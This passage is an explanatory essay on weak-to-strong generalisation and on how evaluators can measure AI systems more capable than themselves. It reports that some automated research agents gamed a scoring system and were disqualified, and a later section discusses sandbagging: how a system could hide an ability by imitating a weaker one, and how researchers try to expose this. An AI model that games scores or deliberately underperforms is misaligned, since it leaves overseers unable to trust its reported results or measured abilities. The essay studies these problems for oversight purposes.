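Two simple changes to training each helped on some tasks but not all. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher's labels disagreed. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest teacher and the largest student. In chess, training in stages helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one.

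### Why doesn't the student just copy its teacher?

Suppose a poor speller sorts 1,000 words into two piles, one for correct spellings and one for misspellings, and puts 300 of them in the wrong pile. He then shows the piles to an excellent speller without saying what they are for. She will soon work it out and can then sort the words better than he did. She already knows how to spell, so his piles only need to show her which skill to use.

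A large language model is in a similar position. Before anyone gives it labels, it is pre-trained to predict huge amounts of text. By then it can probably already tell a positive film review from a negative one, so the labels only need to show that this is the distinction the trainer wants.

Scattered mistakes are also hard to learn. Suppose the poor speller's 300 mistakes follow no pattern. Someone who sorts every word correctly will agree with him on 70 per cent of the words. Someone who, like him, is right 70 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to his, will agree with him on only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a student trained to match his labels will match more of them by becoming more accurate than he is, unless it can memorise or predict his mistakes.

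Burns and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some correct labels until the full set was only as accurate as a weak model's labels. A student model trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

If pre-training supplies the skill, a student with little pre-training shouldn't beat its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using copies of two language models saved at different points in pre-training, 154 of one and 317 of the other. They trained each copy on a smaller model's judgements about which chatbot answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest copies didn't beat their teacher. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. In the theory they offer to explain this, the teacher's systematic mistakes set the final limit on improvement.

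Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for a simple neural network, a weak teacher's labels can bring out a feature that the student's pre-training had narrowed down but not pinpointed. The teacher's errors limit how precisely the student can learn that feature, and the student surpasses the teacher mainly by keeping other abilities the teacher never had. The result supports the idea that the labels point to a skill, but it doesn't explain how a student becomes better than its teacher at the same task.

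Language models may also have an unfair advantage in these experiments, because their pre-training text probably included people answering similar questions correctly. An AI system with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples. Burns and colleagues therefore tested an image model that lacked this advantage because it had learned from unlabelled pictures. Its teacher was AlexNet, a much older image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when it learned from correct labels, so its PGR was about 0.42.

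### When does the student copy the mistakes?

Now suppose the poor speller's mistakes do follow a pattern, and he puts every word with a double letter in the wrong pile. Training will favour a student that learns this habit, because it can match all of his labels, while a student that spells perfectly matches only 70 per cent.

Burns and colleagues created patterns like this on purpose. In one test, they gave the longest examples the wrong labels, and students learned these mistakes much faster than a weak model's ordinary ones. In an extreme version, they made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that rewarded confidence, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

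Ordinary weak models made mistakes that were neither random nor this easy to copy. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, which suggests that very capable systems might copy few of their supervisors' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that people's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because AI systems learn from so much human writing. Systems may become very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person would be wrong.

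A teacher may also be reliable only on easy questions, in which case it might be better to train the student on those alone. Burns and colleagues tried this with correct answers to easy chess puzzles. Students improved on easy and somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before, or slightly worse. On the language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the rest.

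Even with a helpful teacher, more training can make the student less accurate. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something similar can happen in simple linear models. In these models, a student can outperform even a teacher of the same capacity, but only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, the student doesn't learn the task well enough, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors.

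Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language questions by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But Burns and colleagues found that moment by checking the student against the correct answers, which they describe as "cheating".

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels was right, then kept only the labels that looked most reliable. They averaged the results over five multiple-choice tests. With their smallest Qwen model as teacher and their largest as student, the scores were:

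| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the most reliable teacher labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0% |

Training on the most reliable labels was about as good as training on correct answers. However, the network that picked those labels had learned from correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

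The table also shows a weakness of PGR as a measure of supervision. The student was 27 points better than its teacher before it had learned anything from it, so its PGR would already be (79.4 − 52.6) ÷ (87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78. A high PGR therefore shows that the student is much better than the teacher, but not that the teacher's labels caused the difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a score that counts only improvement over the untrained student. On that score, the randomly chosen labels recovered 87 per cent of the possible gain, so in this case even unfiltered labels from a poor teacher were useful.

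### Can AI agents find better methods?

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Both were small Qwen models. The strong student had 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the weak teacher had half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task.

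Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could send a model's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. After five more days, their best PGR was 0.97. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

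Some successful methods were quite simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, relied more on the student's own initial answers in those cases, and reached 0.78. Many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail worked for the agents, which fits evidence from Si and colleagues that experts struggle to predict which research ideas will work.

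The comparison with people favors the agents. The two researchers spent about 110 hours on the problem, assuming they worked eight hours a day, and they were adjusting old methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also request unlimited scores, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on those particular test questions.

Some agents raised their scores without solving the intended problem, by exploiting features of the data or the scoring system in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

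Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the leading ideas to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where people's best result was about half that. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

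Wen and colleagues also tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested was the one that had reached 0.78, so the best idea may not have been tested at this scale. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the large model's own judgement well enough, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two answers.

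In a later study, Anthropic gave automated researchers ten kinds of AI misbehaviour to reduce, including sycophancy and deception. The automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour. Their methods also scored higher than those of 28 people who work on AI safety, but the people had at most eight hours and, unlike the automated researchers, couldn't test and revise their ideas.

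The agents had the advantage of an automatic score. Someone who knew nothing about machine learning could have seen that a method with a PGR of 0.97 had beaten one with 0.23, although it took an expert to notice when an agent had gamed the score. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have.

### What if nobody has the right answers?

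These experiments show that a system can become more capable than the supervisor that trains it. Whether it does depends partly on its pre-training and on whether it copies the supervisor's mistakes. The poor speller could train a system that spells better than he does, as long as the system had already learned to spell and his mistakes were not too regular.

But he couldn't show that he had succeeded. All three scores in the PGR formula come from comparing a model's answers with the correct labels, and the fully supervised student is also trained on them. The experiments simulate a future in which people supervise systems on tasks they can't judge, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have the correct labels for such tasks. Without them, nobody could calculate whether the student had closed 90 per cent of the gap or none of it.

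The supervisor could still see how often the student disagreed with them, but that is little help in judging whether the student is more accurate. In the earlier example, the teacher is right about 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the student answers 28 of the 100 differently. It scores 72 if it is right about 20 of those 28, but 48 if it is right about only eight. The supervisor sees 28 disagreements either way, and if they trust their own labels, they will count all 28 as the student's mistakes.

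Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that more unlabelled data can't solve this problem in general. In one of their examples, the teacher's answers contain an element the student can't learn and so leaves out. The student's average squared error is three points lower than the teacher's if that element is a mistake, and one point higher if it is correct. The questions, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so without any correct answers, no procedure can tell the cases apart reliably better than a coin toss.

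A few correct answers can be enough to tell whether a student outperforms its teacher. If 30 randomly chosen disagreements between the 60 per cent teacher and the 72 per cent student were checked against correct answers, the student would be expected to be right in about 21, and would almost certainly be right in most of them. Li and Cai ran simulations with up to 256 supervisors at once, and needed between about 100 and 750 correct labels to tell which of them a student would outperform. Their proofs cover only simple linear learners and their data are artificial, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. People could get correct answers for some tasks from a proof checker or by waiting for the outcome, but for other tasks they may not be able to get even 30.

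Researchers also use correct answers to decide which training methods to keep, which they couldn't do on a task without known answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for later tests. Anthropic's agents had a PGR to guide them throughout their five days.

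Researchers could instead develop a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on a task without them. This is reasonable, but it works only if the method carries over, and Anthropic's results on that were mixed. If the researchers had taken the idea that reached 0.75 on mathematics and used it on coding without correct answers to test it against, they would have made the system worse at coding and had no way to measure the decline.

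## How can an evaluator measure ability above their own?

PGR requires known answers, and few tasks outside mathematics have a proof checker. To measure AI systems on tasks with neither, evaluators need evidence they can use without being as good as the system.

### Contests

A chess club secretary who barely knows how the pieces move can still find out who plays best, because she can see who wins. Elo ratings, which Engels and colleagues borrowed from chess for their oversight games, turn these results into numbers. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

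A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If Anna is rated 1,800 and Ben 1,600, the power is −200 ÷ 400, or −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32. Anna's expected score is therefore 1 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.76, so she should score about 76 points in 100 games against Ben. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If a game can change a rating by at most 20 points, Anna gains about 5 rating points for beating Ben and loses about 15 for losing to him.

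The secretary never has to assess a move. She can use this method to rank both grandmasters and programs that beat every grandmaster, as long as a chain of games connects them.

The ratings only describe how players do against one another, though. If one program wins every game, the results show it is the best but not by how much. A single number can also mislead when strength depends on the opponent. If three programs each reliably beat one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors, their ratings would be equal and would wrongly predict an even match every time.

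Most work also lacks a clear result, like checkmate, that decides who won. Public chatbot leaderboards use formulas similar to those for chess ratings, but people vote on which of two answers wins. The arithmetic still works, but a system can raise its rating by pleasing the voters. After training, Wen and colleagues' models won more approval although they gave hardly any more correct answers, so they would have climbed such a leaderboard.

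### Outcomes

Experiments also have visible results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used these results to measure one part of research judgement: deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The alternative is to ask experts which ideas look promising, but Si and colleagues' reviewers were poor at judging that.

Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test described the experiments it wanted, and the same separate coding agent ran them each time and reported the results. Twenty-four human experts also worked under these rules, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip.

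The researchers then compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). As with the scores of Anthropic's agents, a layperson could read that result, but building the problems took expertise.

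Comparison with human experts stops measuring improvement once a model beats the best expert's final score, because scoring higher doesn't change the model's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converted the results into human units. This works like the chain of games in chess.

An evaluator who sees only a good score can also miss bad research habits. The strongest human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. This habit could matter more in a field with noisier results.

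TasteVal's biggest limit is that its problems came with a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid how they calculated the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, a choice that may take years to prove right or wrong.

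An evaluator can also check predictions against what happens, as in Goldman's example of the eclipse. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. Nobody can predict that variation, so they used it to estimate how accurate the best possible predictions would be. The models had closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score would equal the last one. So an evaluator who can't predict the results can still estimate how close a system comes to the best possible predictions.

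### Contradictions

An evaluator who can't wait for an outcome can check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that broke simple logical rules. A chess engine gave opposite assessments of two equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, although a record can only stand or be beaten. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his criminal record.

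An evaluator can see that the engine was wrong about at least one of those boards without understanding chess strategy. Contradictions can also set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two forms that must have the same answer, and the system contradicts itself on eight of them. Then at least eight of its 200 answers, or 4 per cent, are wrong.

But the other 92 pairs could all be consistently wrong. Someone who always forecasts that the 100 metres record will stand forever is consistent but almost certainly wrong. Training a system to avoid contradictions might only make its mistakes more consistent.

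### Panels of experts

An AI system can reach the right outcome after making dangerous decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make decisions about hospital patients step by step, with only the evidence available at each point. Among the runs on one hospital's records that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2 per cent included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Checking only the final diagnosis would have missed this, so someone had to judge the decisions directly.

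The trouble is that experts often disagree. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 decisions, each of which an AI judge had flagged as a system's first error in a case. Their agreement on whether the decision really contained an error had a kappa of 0.28. Kappa, which Chakrabarty and colleagues also used to compare readers, corrects agreement for chance:

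kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each find an error in 80 per cent of decisions would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone, with both finding an error in 64 per cent and neither finding one in 4 per cent. A kappa of 0.28 means they achieve 28 per cent of the 32 points between chance and perfect agreement, or about 9 points. They therefore agree on about 77 per cent of decisions, and most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

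The raters agreed even less on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16), and barely more than chance on whether it was clinically unacceptable (0.04). These decisions may have been unusually hard to judge, because an AI judge had already flagged all 50 as wrong. Still, any estimate of how often these systems are unsafe depends heavily on who rates the decisions. For the main results, Chen and colleagues combined three ratings of each decision and had senior physicians settle the widest disagreements. This gave them a usable standard, but other physicians might have set a different one.

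Experts can agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *PRBench* (2025), experts checked AI answers to professional tasks against lists of specific criteria, and pairs of experts reached a kappa of 0.59. The tasks also differed, so the lists may not fully explain the higher agreement. Experts using these lists also can't give credit for something valuable that the lists' writers didn't think of.

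An evaluator who scores systems by how often they agree with the panel can't properly measure a system that is better than the panel. A system that copies the panel's mistakes will score higher than one that is always right, just as a student that copied the poor speller's mistakes would match more of his labels than a perfect speller would.

### AI judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. They can grade well when somebody has already supplied the right answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' memory, an AI judge with the reference answers matched human graders on 92.67 per cent of 300 answers. *PRBench* reports results for three AI judges, two of which agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

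Without that help, the judge's own ability matters much more. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges struggled to grade answers to questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. One question in its data asks for a comparison of three ways to report a stake in another company. A judge that confuses two of them could mark a correct explanation wrong and accept a muddled one. The paper recommends giving the judge a correct answer written by a person, but an evaluator lacks such an answer when the system knows more than anyone available.

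Asking several AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared six of them on tasks in which AI agents used software tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1 per cent of verdicts when they had the correct answers and on 92.6 per cent when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher agreement to the instructions pushing the judges towards the same verdicts, rather than to genuine consensus. An evaluator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the judges more when they lacked the correct answers.

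AI judges also favour systems that make the same mistakes they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models graded answers without an answer key. A judge's scores correlated strongly with each graded model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average, and some of the correlation remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

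These models are old, but Goel and colleagues also found that different models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that continues, it will be harder to find an AI judge that can detect another model's mistakes.

How closely AI judges agree with human examiners on law exams can depend heavily on the set-up. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an AI judge's marks for a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. *GPBam* (2026) cites a more encouraging study of German exam scripts, in which three AI judges with the full grading materials together matched expert marks more closely than the best of them did alone.

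An evaluator can also correct for a judge's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as true. In a simple version, suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and it approves 78 per cent of a new system's answers. If the system's true accuracy is *a*, then 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.78, so *a* is 80 per cent. But if the new system's wrong answers are more convincing and the judge approves 50 per cent of them, the true accuracy is only 70 per cent.

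The evaluator therefore still needs some answers that experts have checked. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, no correction of this kind can cut the number of checked answers needed by more than half. If measuring a system to within three percentage points would take 1,000 checked answers, an evaluator using such a judge would still need at least 500.

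Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate every decision and clinicians rate a random sample of the cases. The AI judge rated 50.0 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent by the clinicians' standard.

### Checking a random sample

An ordinary user can also pay an expert to check a sample. Suppose a hotel owner who reads no Japanese uses an AI system to translate 2,000 messages to guests. A translator who spends three minutes on each message would need 100 hours to check them all, but only seven to check 140 chosen at random. If the translator finds no errors in those 140, what does the owner know about the rest?

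Let *p* be the share of messages with an error. The chance that one randomly chosen message is fine is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The owner can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. For 140 clean checks, *p* is about 3/140, or 2.1 per cent. The owner can expect no more than about 43 faulty messages among the 2,000, and there may be far fewer.

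| Checks with no errors | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the translator finds one error in the 140 translations, the limit rises to about 3.3 per cent. The owner can still use them if a few clumsy messages don't matter. But she can't rule out a rare grave insult this way, because the translator would have to check about 30,000 messages without finding one to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains such an insult.

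The rule applies only if the sample is random, not if the owner sends the translator the 140 shortest messages or the ones the AI system was most confident about. The rule also assumes that the translator notices every error. If she notices only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. If the AI system follows a false rule of grammar that she also believes, she will never notice errors of that kind, however many messages she checks.

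The same rule applies to the chess program that wins every game. If it wins all 100 games against the best opponent available, its chance of winning a game is probably above 97 per cent, so its rating should be at least about 600 points higher than the opponent's. The results would look the same if its rating were 2,000 points higher.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the rule to work out when someone can safely stop checking AI drafts. In its example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, so it saves more time than it takes, on average, only if the draft's chance of containing an error is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 per cent. To show that the error rate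 is below this, the worker needs 352 clean drafts in a row, all on the same kind of task.

### Does a good record carry over to another subject?

Good results from an AI system on a subject you know are not enough reason to trust it on one you don't, because a random sample represents only the work it was drawn from. A lawyer who finds no mistakes in 140 contract summaries has learned very little about how often the same system gets drug doses wrong.

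The system may have learned from much more text about one subject than about the other. The lawyer also asks better questions about law because she knows which facts to include, whereas the patients in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms. So part of her good record with the system comes from her own legal knowledge, which she can't rely on when she asks about medicine.

People can also forget that a source has been unreliable when they move to a subject they know less well. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, describes how readers notice glaring mistakes in news reports about their own field, then believe everything they read about other fields. King, who evaluates programmes for a living, always finds something to correct when AI drafts a text on a topic he knows well. But when he was in a supermarket and asked an AI tool which gluten-free flour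 to use for fish batter, he took its advice. He is more worried about evaluators who accept an AI literature review in an unfamiliar field and build a project on it.

Lijo tested how a misleading track record affects checking, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. The reviewer could check nine figures in each AI-written business brief against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but someone who assumes that an AI's error rate on an easier subject also holds for a harder one would underestimate its errors in the same way.

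The best remedy is to check a small sample of work in the new subject. Even 30 clean checks in that subject are better evidence about it than thousands in another field.

### Can a system hide its ability?

The systems discussed so far have been trying to do well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) presents a theory of what an evaluator can learn when a system might not be trying to do well. The theory describes each person or AI system by which inputs it can tell apart. Grouping the inputs that look identical to that person or system gives what mathematicians call a partition. A system has to treat inputs the same way if it can't tell them apart.

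In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can tell only ten kinds apart. The judge shows a system each solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution.

A judge can tell that a system distinguishes at least as much as the judge does, but not whether it distinguishes more. A system that misreads 8 as 3 must reply to both digits in the same way, so it will get at least one wrong. But a system that reads only the final answer can pass every time, and so can one that also notices flawed reasoning. If both systems always reply with valid reasoning and the right digit, their replies are identical, so the judge can't tell them apart.

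A system that knows how the judge works could use this to hide its ability. If an evaluator assumes that any system that fails the test is hiding something, the evaluator will accuse the honest system that misreads 8 and clear the one that is hiding its ability to follow the reasoning.

A better judge would also read the reasoning, so a cooperative system could show that it notices flaws in it. A system hiding this ability could keep ignoring the reasoning and fail, as a weaker system would. The better judge can therefore confirm more abilities, but it still can't tell whether a system that fails is hiding an ability or lacks it.

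An AI system can hide its ability, just as a student can fail an exam on purpose. The theory implies that neither harder questions nor a better judge will expose a perfect imitation of a weaker system, although a better judge may expose an imperfect imitation.

The results depend on strong assumptions. Each reply can depend only on the current input, not on earlier ones, and the system can tell two inputs apart either perfectly or not at all. The judge can be sure of catching a weakness only by trying every input, which is impossible for real systems. Mahran proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a system could work it out or would try to.

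Being able to tell inputs apart also falls far short of competence. A system that can copy its input word for word will pass Mahran's test without understanding any of it. Most language models can do this, so passing it is weak evidence of their skill. The argument about hiding is more relevant to them, because they can also give deliberately bad answers.

Under the theory, people can still confirm some abilities they lack. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, the chance of her being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He can't see the difference, but he can check her answers because he knows when he swapped the balls. An answer key or a chess result helps an evaluator in the same way. But a poor score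 wouldn't prove that the friend is colour-blind, because she could guess on purpose to seem so.

According to Mahran, adding another judge helps only if it can distinguish cases that all the existing judges confuse. Mahran also describes comparing a system's answers with a source the system can't influence, such as a log of its actions. Asking the system to explain itself is less useful, because it controls the explanation too.

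Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by changing the model itself. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' internal numbers, which normally makes a model perform worse. When models had been instructed to underperform, some amount of noise improved their performance in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Other researchers trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, and further training on a few good examples often brought the ability back. These methods can reveal some hidden abilities, but they can't prove that a model has none.

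Whether a system hides its abilities matters less to someone who only wants good work, because an ability it never uses doesn't help them. It matters much more to an evaluator who has to show that a system can't help someone build a weapon. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests alone can't show this unless the evaluator assumes the system is cooperating.

### Testing the people instead

All these methods need people who understand the work at least well enough to write the problems, check the samples or notice cheating. AI companies could lose that understanding as AI does more of their research. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test whether a company has lost it.

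Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI-assisted research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The staff responsible would then explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would need to thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, but wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. No single person would have to understand everything, as long as someone on the team understood each important part.

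If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it could show the necessary understanding. After repeated failures, the team would lose permission to release its work, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that lets a team continue only if it can explain its work to auditors. Such audits wouldn't measure how capable an AI system is, and a team could explain its work well and still be wrong about it. The auditors would also have to understand the research well enough to recognise a bad explanation.
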